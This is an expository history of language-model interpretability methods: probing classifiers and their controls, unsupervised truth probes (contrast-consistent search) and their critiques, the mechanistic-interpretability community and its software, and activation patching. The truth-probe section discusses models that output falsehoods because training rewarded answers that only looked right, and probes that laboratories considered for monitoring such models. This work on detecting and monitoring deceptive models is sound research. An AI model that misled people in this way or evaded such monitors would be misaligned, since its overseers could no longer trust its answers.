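W holds a set of weights for each label, and b a constant. For each label, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds the constant. Softmax then converts the sums into probabilities. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are 2 and 1 for the word "dog", and the weights are (1, 0) for "noun" and (0, 1) for "verb". If the constants are zero, the sums are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 73 percent for "noun" and 27 percent for "verb".

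Fitting adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in the fitting, because a probe with many weights can memorise its training examples.

Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong ImageNet label 99 percent of the time. The error fell to 94 percent after the first of the 16 blocks they measured and to 31 percent after the last. The later layers can contain no more information about a photograph than the pixels do, but they present it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code, which contains the same information but doesn't let a person quickly recognize the lion.

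A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how easy some information is to extract. Many early papers drew stronger conclusions from it.

### Ready-made tasks for language

The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing in language research to two papers from 2015. Probing suited the field because linguists had spent decades labelling text with parts of speech, sentence structure and the names of people and places. Researchers could run these datasets through a new language model and fit a probe.

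Two collections of tasks made this even easier. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) offered ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. The tasks included counting the words in a sentence, identifying the tense of its main verb and detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The sentences came from a collection of books, and an automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, released the data and tools hoping they would become standard. They distributed the tasks with *SentEval* (2018), a toolkit with scripts for downloading datasets and a simple interface for testing a model.

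*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) covered eight kinds of task and took most of its labels from existing collections. The team tested four language models with public weights and code, since other researchers were most likely to use those. The models did much better than word vectors that ignore context on syntax, but only slightly better on meaning. This team also published its code.

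Each new set of results gave the next researcher more to compare with, the kind of increasing return Arthur described. The field had standardised its tasks but not its probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found "little consensus" on how to design probes. Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with layers of their own, were at least as popular as linear ones.

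A high score could mislead in two ways. The probe might have learned to compute the answer from whatever the activations preserved, or the network might contain the information without using it. Conneau and colleagues noticed an example of the first problem in their data. Averaging a sentence's word vectors gave good results on the tense of the main verb, even though averaging discards word order. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could do well without identifying the main verb.

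### Probing an untrained network

The first warning was in Alain and Bengio's own paper. They fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 percent on the raw image to 2 percent on the random layers.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found the same effect in language. They used LSTMs, which predate the transformer and read a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running memory. Their nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, chose among 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared it with a simple rule that gives each word its most common tag.

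| Source of the tags | Accuracy with all training labels (%) | Accuracy with 1% of the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Probe on the best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 |

When probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network improved on the simple rule by slightly more than half as much as the trained network did. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so a probe with enough examples can learn which scrambled pattern goes with which words and memorise their tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify neighbouring words, and found that these probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

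With 1 percent of the labels, memorising no longer worked, and the untrained network did worse than the simple rule, while the trained network lost only about two points. Training had therefore made parts of speech much easier to extract, but a researcher who looked only at the 97 percent figure would have greatly overestimated how much training contributed.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

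They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a popular LSTM language model:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. On a second task, finding the word that another word grammatically depends on, it scored slightly higher with random labels (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons helped and barely reduced accuracy.

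The control could also change a conclusion about the network. Researchers had compared layers by probe accuracy, and ELMo's first layer beat its second on part-of-speech tagging, 97.2 to 96.6 percent. But the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because it preserves each word's identity more clearly, which helps a probe memorise tags.

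This explanation also exposes a weakness in the control. Accuracy on the control task reflects the network as well as the probe, because the random tags depend on word identity, which the network supplies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this matters. Its new probe, which prompts the language model, had a selectivity of only 19.8 points. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

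Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to the design of the control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise. They preferred to measure how much information about a property is lost when the activations pass through a chosen function. Later work that Belinkov cites found the two approaches almost equivalent. In practice, random tags suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build an equivalent control for whole sentences.

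### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

If a probe can eventually learn almost anything, the effort it needs may be more informative than its final score. Voita and Titov (2020) measured this effort in bits in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine two people who both have the activations. One also has the labels and must send them to the other. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4.

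The recipient doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must account for the probe too. One method adds the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The other starts with a probe fitted to 0.1 percent of the labels, uses it to encode the next batch, refits it on everything sent so far and repeats until the data run out. A probe that needs many examples to predict well uses more bits on the early batches. Ordinary probing software can run this second method because it only requires fitting the same probe several times.

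On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe reached 97.5 percent accuracy on real tags and 91.9 percent on random ones. Counting the probe's weights, the real tags took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470. Without a probe, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but they still took more kilobits to send (267 against 163). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on these word vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

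Description length was less decisive about untrained networks. Voita and Titov used Tenney and colleagues' part-of-speech data to compare ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Encoding the tags took 483 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 273 with a random layer on top and 209 with the trained layer. The random layer achieved about three-quarters of the trained layer's saving, or 62 percent by the batch method. Mixing in information from neighbouring words makes tags easier to predict, even if the network has learned little about grammar. Researchers who use description length therefore still need a random-network control.

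### Deleting a property

None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a grammatical property had the same value in every example. The property could not have helped with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to test use directly. They worked with BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in activation space that it relied on, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat constant guessing. For a single direction w, the deletion is

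h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 7 and w · w = 2, so the new activation is h − (7/2)w = (−0.5, 0.5). Its weighted sum along w is zero, so a probe that relies on w gets no information from it.

They then let BERT continue from the altered activations and checked how often it still predicted the right word. Deleting any direction may make predictions worse, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time.

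| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deleting the property (%) | Word prediction after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

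The probes could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

The random deletions matter most for the result on grammatical dependency. Removing dependency information meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs dependency information, but only about five points of the 87-point fall in accuracy are specific to it. Their evidence that BERT needs part-of-speech information is far stronger.

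The result for phrases has limits too. In these runs, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletions. BERT may also have used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

Some probes do find information that a network uses. Belinkov cites a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Probe accuracy alone can't distinguish this case from that of BERT's phrase boundaries, so each claim that a network uses information needs its own intervention.

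### How far the controls spread

By the time of his review, Belinkov could recommend a fairly complete procedure. Researchers should set upper and lower bounds for the probe's score, include a suitable control, measure the probe's complexity if they care how easily a property can be extracted, and intervene on the network if they want to claim that it uses the property. He did not insist that every study do all of this. He noted that numerous studies had used probes "as is" but gave no count of how many included controls.

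Researchers who studied probing itself nevertheless corrected the method quickly. Zhang and Bowman's results appeared in 2018, and by 2020 researchers had also introduced random labels, description lengths and deletion experiments. Conneau and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues had included untrained or randomised networks in the papers that introduced their tasks, so the most convenient examples to copy already contained a control. Adding random labels is also easy, because it only requires fitting the same probe again. Researchers could correct their use of probes without giving up their datasets, software or comparisons with earlier papers.

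These controls are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description lengths.

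*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting which step an activation came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same step and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

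These papers show that careful researchers still use controls, but not how many others leave them out. On the available evidence, probing was not locked in. The most questionable habit was using large nonlinear probes without a control, and by 2019 there was an easy alternative that was about as accurate at tagging parts of speech.

### A truth probe without labels

Ordinary probes need correct labels, which seriously limits their use in AI safety. A language model may output falsehoods because it imitates human errors or because its training rewarded answers that only looked right. If people can't tell which answers are true, they can't label examples to train a truth probe.

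Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to replace the labels with logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It collects the activations for both and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from one and the average for all the "No" texts from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

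[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which make both answers likely, give 1.13. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate in their evaluation.

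CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of those datasets. On average, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, correctly answered questions lowered the model's accuracy similarly, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

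Burns and colleagues also tried a method that didn't use the logical formula. They took the difference between the two activations for each question and used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This gave 70.1 percent, almost as much as CCS. They saw the result as evidence that truth is a prominent feature of the activations, but their critics later read it differently. It could equally mean that the logic added very little and that both methods find whatever is most prominent.

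### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued for the second reading. They first proved that the formula can't single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities would always add up to one, and one of them would always be zero, so the total would be zero, the best possible score.

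The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and in many runs its probe perfectly identified the added word instead.

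They then replaced the random word with a statement of what a character called Alice thought of the film. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result. They acknowledged that the probes may instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, which doesn't depend on the review either.

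In a subtler version, the prompt included the information that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but not her answer to the question being tested. Nearly half of the CCS probes still matched her wrong answers about companies, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods were mostly correct, so this failure was more specific to CCS.

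The "Banana" distraction was artificial, and without such distractions CCS worked about as well as Burns and colleagues had reported. But ordinary text is full of other people's opinions, and a model that predicts text well probably has to represent them. These opinions can be as logically consistent as the truth, so requiring a probe to satisfy more rules of logic may not rule them out. A researcher who has the correct answers can notice that a probe is tracking Alice's opinion instead of the truth, but CCS was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

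Criticism of CCS came sooner than the controls for linguistic probes had. Huben published doubts in the same month as the original paper, and Roger and Emmons published critical analyses by May 2023. Farquhar and colleagues at Google thank Collin Burns for discussions or comments on their draft.

When correct answers are available, a labelled probe is the better choice, and it worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Laboratories later considered this type of probe for monitoring their models. It doesn't replace CCS for the purpose CCS was designed for, because its labels record what people believe, and people will sometimes be wrong about questions that a more capable model can answer. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether it will be harder to obtain reliable labels or to find a truth probe that works without them.

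## 2020–2024: A safety-focused community forms around shared software and training

Language researchers built linear probes and, for the most part, corrected them. Between 2020 and 2024, a second group took up many of the same questions about language models. Many of its members came from outside the field because they worried about AI safety, and they brought their own name for the work, software and courses. Shared tools and training help newcomers start quickly, but can also lead them to the same methods, and the same model, before anyone has compared the alternatives.

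### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

In March 2020, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI began a series of articles about circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out one behaviour. They tried to work out what the neurons in image classifiers computed from the networks' weights, rather than scoring pixels as saliency maps do. Olah called this "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he has confirmed more than once that he coined the term to separate circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated image research and were attracting growing criticism.

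The work moved to language models in 2021, after several of the researchers had left for Anthropic. In their first report on transformers, they compared interpreting a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2022 they described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a news article has already mentioned Michael Jordan and "Michael" comes up again, an induction head looks back to the word that followed the first "Michael" and makes "Jordan" more likely. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that links each word to the one before it.

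Circuit analysis was new in image research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a direct continuation of existing work in language research. Language researchers had been linking models' behaviour to particular neurons, layers and attention heads since about 2016, and had held a popular annual workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. But machine learning research then focused mostly on images. At one leading conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the computational-linguistics ones.

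The meaning of the new term soon broadened. Strictly, a mechanistic explanation identifies the internal steps that cause an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people also used the word for any study of weights or activations, for anything written by members of the newer community, and eventually for interpretability as a whole. Gradient-based scores, the basis of many saliency maps, came back into use as a "mechanistic" tool.

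A later forum post from the safety community, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, describes the same drift and presents it as reasonable. One reply calls it "perverse" to apply "mech interp" to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and another recommends Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper to everyone entering the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to restore a strict meaning, under which an explanation must be causal and falsifiable.

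### Parallel communities and repeated discoveries

Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its research on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would help people build more dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with academics. Many language researchers didn't know this work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newer community may have mistaken these researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

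The two groups therefore duplicated some of each other's work. The clearest example is activation patching, which teams led by Vig and by Geiger each applied to neural networks in 2020. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and later led Google DeepMind's, wrote a 2022 guide to the field that credited the technique to a paper from that year known as ROME. He made the same attribution in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which he wrote to teach his own software, TransformerLens. Reading lists in popular tutorials also tended to start with work from 2021 or 2022.

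Adopting a method without the criticism that came with it is more serious for research than misplaced credit, which does little damage. By 2020, language researchers had learned a lot about how probes can mislead. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed that work, complained publicly that a prominent paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the omissions included direct precedents and better baselines. Other academics posted similar complaints about "reinvented" tools.

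These posts are examples and don't show how often rediscovery happened. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and they assign papers to one community or the other by the authors' backgrounds. But they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda, and the dates of the patching papers support it.

The newer community's replies were mixed. In his guide, Nanda said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", and pointed to its culture and research taste. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that its researchers were not engaging with the older community's specialist venues. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with being among the first to study systematically how neural networks work internally, though he admits that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view. The division has since narrowed. Nanda helped write the 2025 review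 of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, as did Geiger, one of the pioneers of patching.

Funding and student interest also drew the groups together. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell, said in 2024 that it was the topic that most excited prospective doctoral students. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that these incentives encouraged researchers from the older community to adopt the label. The grants and student interest are documented, but the motive is an inference, and some researchers may simply have wanted the newer community to read their work.

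### What TransformerLens does for its users

When Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, he found plenty of free software for training and running language models but very little for examining them. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, modelling its core features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool.

A user loads a model with one line of code. Another line runs text through it and returns the output and the model's internal activations, each stored under a fixed name. The user can then look up, for example, the first layer's attention pattern, which is a grid for each head showing how strongly it draws on each earlier word.

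To change an activation, the user writes a hook, a short function that runs when the model reaches a chosen point. The function receives the activation, and the model continues with whatever the function returns. In the TransformerLens demonstration, a hook sets the values in one attention head to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rises from 4.00 to 5.45 on a single sentence. Loss is a logarithm, so the probability the model gives to the correct word falls, on average, to about a quarter of what it was. Activation patching needs only a hook that returns an activation saved from another run, and two loops repeat the experiment at every layer and word.

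The library ran its own version of every model. Its developers rewrote each architecture to fit one common design and copied the trained weights into it. An experiment written for one model would then work on another, but the developers had to repeat this work for every new architecture, and any mismatch with the original could cause bugs. By default, the software also rearranged the weights to make them easier to analyse, so the activations it showed differed slightly from the original model's.

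Some experiments remained difficult because saving every activation can take too much memory when the model or the text is large. Researchers also often had to wait for TransformerLens to support the model they wanted. Larson (2026), its maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding models had been the biggest problem with the earlier versions, and that support lagged behind the field.

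TransformerLens spread anyway. A commenter on Manifund's 2025 fundraising page, *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The *transformer-lens* entry in depscope, a software directory, lists 19,350 weekly downloads for a 2026 version. Neither figure is a count of researchers, since one person can own several repositories and automated systems also download packages.

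The library had little funding relative to this use. On the same page, its maintainer at the time, Bryce Meyer, asked for $10,000 for two months' work on a replacement for the rewriting system, plus $3,000 for a colleague. Nanda paid for the two months and disclosed that he had created the software. A shortage of paid developers may therefore have caused at least some of the delay in supporting new models.

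### nnsight and pyvene

Two other free libraries avoid the rewriting. One is nnsight, which *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents as a way to study very large models. The user writes ordinary code inside a marked block, and the software records the instructions and inserts them into the original model's calculation when it runs. Because the recorded experiment is separate from the model, the user can also send it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded on its own computers.

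*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) lets users describe an experiment as a configuration that lists the layers and components to alter and the kind of change to make. They can save the configuration and share it along with the altered model. pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which reuse the same component at every step, so an ordinary hook would fire each time. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result of the ROME paper in about 20 lines of code.

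Their software can also train an intervention by searching for the direction in activation space that changes the output in a chosen way. In one demonstration, they looked for gender in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that had to continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun. A linear probe identified the gender with 100 percent accuracy at almost every location they tested. The trained intervention changed the pronoun at far fewer locations, which again shows that a probe can find information where the model doesn't use it.

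| Library | Model it runs | How the user sets up an experiment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, before 2026 | A rewritten copy | Named activations and hooks | Each new architecture needs a rewrite |
| nnsight | The original | Ordinary code, recorded and run later | Component names differ between models |
| pyvene | The original | A configuration that can be shared | Complex interventions are less efficient |

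Speed gives little reason to choose one of the three libraries over the others. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that activation patching on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with each, although TransformerLens took about three times as long to load the model. They advise people with their own hardware to choose by ease of use, features and compatibility with existing work. Compatibility favours whichever library a research group already uses, which is another case of increasing returns.

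Using the original model has its own risks. Most researchers load open models through Hugging Face's software, which names the same component differently in different models. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update that changed the form in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations, which broke many interpretability experiments without producing an error message. Dumas's library, built on nnsight, uses the same component names for every model and tests each model as it loads.

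In April 2026, almost two years after Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper, TransformerLens also began wrapping the original models. Larson reports that the new version supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2 came out. Existing code still runs through a compatibility layer, so users did not have to abandon their old experiments to benefit from the change. Researchers were therefore not locked in to the rewritten models, even if many remained attached to the names and habits they had learned.

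### Courses, problem lists and mentors

The TransformerLens front page also served to recruit researchers. It said that the bar for entry was low and that newcomers could solve important problems with a small model in a free online notebook. It linked to Nanda's beginner's guide, his list of 200 open problems, and tutorials by Callum McDougall with exercises, solutions and "snippets to copy". Other people also wrote introductions, such as *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*.

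McDougall's tutorials formed the interpretability part of ARENA, an intensive course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. Its fourth edition covered TransformerLens, induction heads and indirect object identification in a single week. Indirect object identification is a sentence-completion task: if a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has Mary handing milk to somebody, the model should supply "John". Researchers at Redwood had published a circuit for this task in 2022. For its seventh edition, ARENA offered as sample material a lesson on replicating their paper, and suggested applying its method to other circuits as a final project.

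The ARENA course is small, with 29 in-person participants in January and February 2026. ARENA reports that participants in the previous edition raised their average confidence in mechanistic interpretability from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10, though these are self-ratings and don't measure skill. The material reaches more people than attend in person, because it is online and at least one other course has reused it. It also teaches more than one library, since McDougall also wrote an nnsight tutorial for ARENA.

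A larger programme, MATS, pays newcomers to do research under experienced mentors. Its winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars, chosen from 429 applicants. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of their final talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37 percent. Scholars also rated their technical skills, in response to a question that gave the ability to use TransformerLens as an example.

The organisers worried that their choice of mentors could unintentionally change what the whole field worked on, because they had about 60 places in a field they estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers. They decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in the next programme and increase work on testing and controlling AI systems. This is unusually direct evidence that a training programme noticed a concentration in one research area and tried to correct it.

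The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist grantmaker, funded 30 of the 42 scholars who asked it to support an extension of their work after the programme. MATS received money from Open Philanthropy, the largest effective-altruist funder, and from smaller donors. Forum publishing also continued, and LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication in MATS's 2024 survey of 72 former scholars.

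Nanda created the software, the guide and the problem list, and he also trained researchers. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025), he reports having mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. At the time, seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI laboratories. Joseph Bloom, a former maintainer of TransformerLens whom Nanda mentored, now heads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

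These links show how a method could spread quickly, but not what the same people would have studied otherwise. MATS noted that prospective scholars and mentors were already strongly interested in mechanistic interpretability, so the programme responded to demand as well as adding to it.

### GPT-2 small as the usual test model

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has roughly a hundred million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Nanda's demonstration and the 50-line tutorial both start with it, and Redwood found its indirect-object circuit in it. The first examples for Wu and colleagues' competing software also load a GPT-2 model, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed their own software on the indirect-object sentences.

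The model runs on a free online computer, and a researcher can switch off each of its 144 heads in turn within a short session. Induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers had described in other models, are easy to find in it. When the TransformerLens demonstration gives it 50 random word fragments and then repeats them, its predictions go from terrible to very good as the repetition starts. Researchers can also compare a new method's results with earlier ones. But Redwood found its circuit by intervening on the model, including by patching, so a new method that recovers the circuit matches an older method's result and may share that method's errors.

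The teaching material shows that GPT-2 small was a default, but not how much published research used it. The nearest available figure covers weak models in general. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from an existing survey of interpretability, identified the largest open model each paper studied, and recorded its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. In 60.6 percent of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40 percent.

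More capable open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware and engineering held researchers back. That explanation is plausible, but they did not ask the researchers.

Relying on GPT-2 small also limited what researchers could learn. OpenAI trained it only to continue text, so researchers can't use it to study how a modern chatbot follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. The indirect-object task is unusually convenient because it has a one-word answer and an obvious wrong alternative, and swapping one name produces a matching sentence for comparison. Success on it is weak evidence that the same methods can explain a long answer or a plan.

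A researcher who tests software only on GPT-2 small will miss problems that arise only in newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each word passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny numerical error can send a word to a different block and have a much larger effect on the output.

GPT-2 small remained a sensible choice for teaching and for a first test of a new method because it was cheap and familiar. It was a poor substitute for larger models when researchers wanted to study abilities it lacked, but cost was a good reason to use it anyway until they could share access to something better. NDIF began to offer shared access in 2024 with a pilot that let outside researchers run experiments on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

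## 2020–2026: Activation patching becomes the standard causal test

Activation patching tests directly whether a network uses the information that a linear probe can find in it. Researchers first applied patching to language models in 2020, and two papers from 2022 made it popular. By late 2023 they knew that ordinary choices in setting up the experiment could change which parts of a model looked important. Researchers could fix several of these problems by changing a setting, so patching should have been easier to correct than a method they had to abandon.

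### Three runs of one model

Activation patching can test which parts of a model matter when it recalls, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks the method into three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
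3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation carried information that the model uses to choose the city.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next word before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here the measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

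(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5

In the clean run, "Paris" is about 20 times as likely as "Rome". In the corrupted run, "Rome" is 2.7 times as likely as "Paris", and the patch reverses that ratio. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest and plots the results.

The shares don't have to add up to 1. If one attention head passes the city to another, restoring either head may bring back the whole answer, in which case both score 1.

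Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one ruins the answer.

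### Two starting points in 2020

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed mediation analysis from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

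Vig et al. (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure one neuron's part in this, they kept the word "nurse", set the neuron's activation to its value in the "man" run, and measured how much the ratio changed. They could run the same sentence with and without the change, whereas medical researchers can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Much of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

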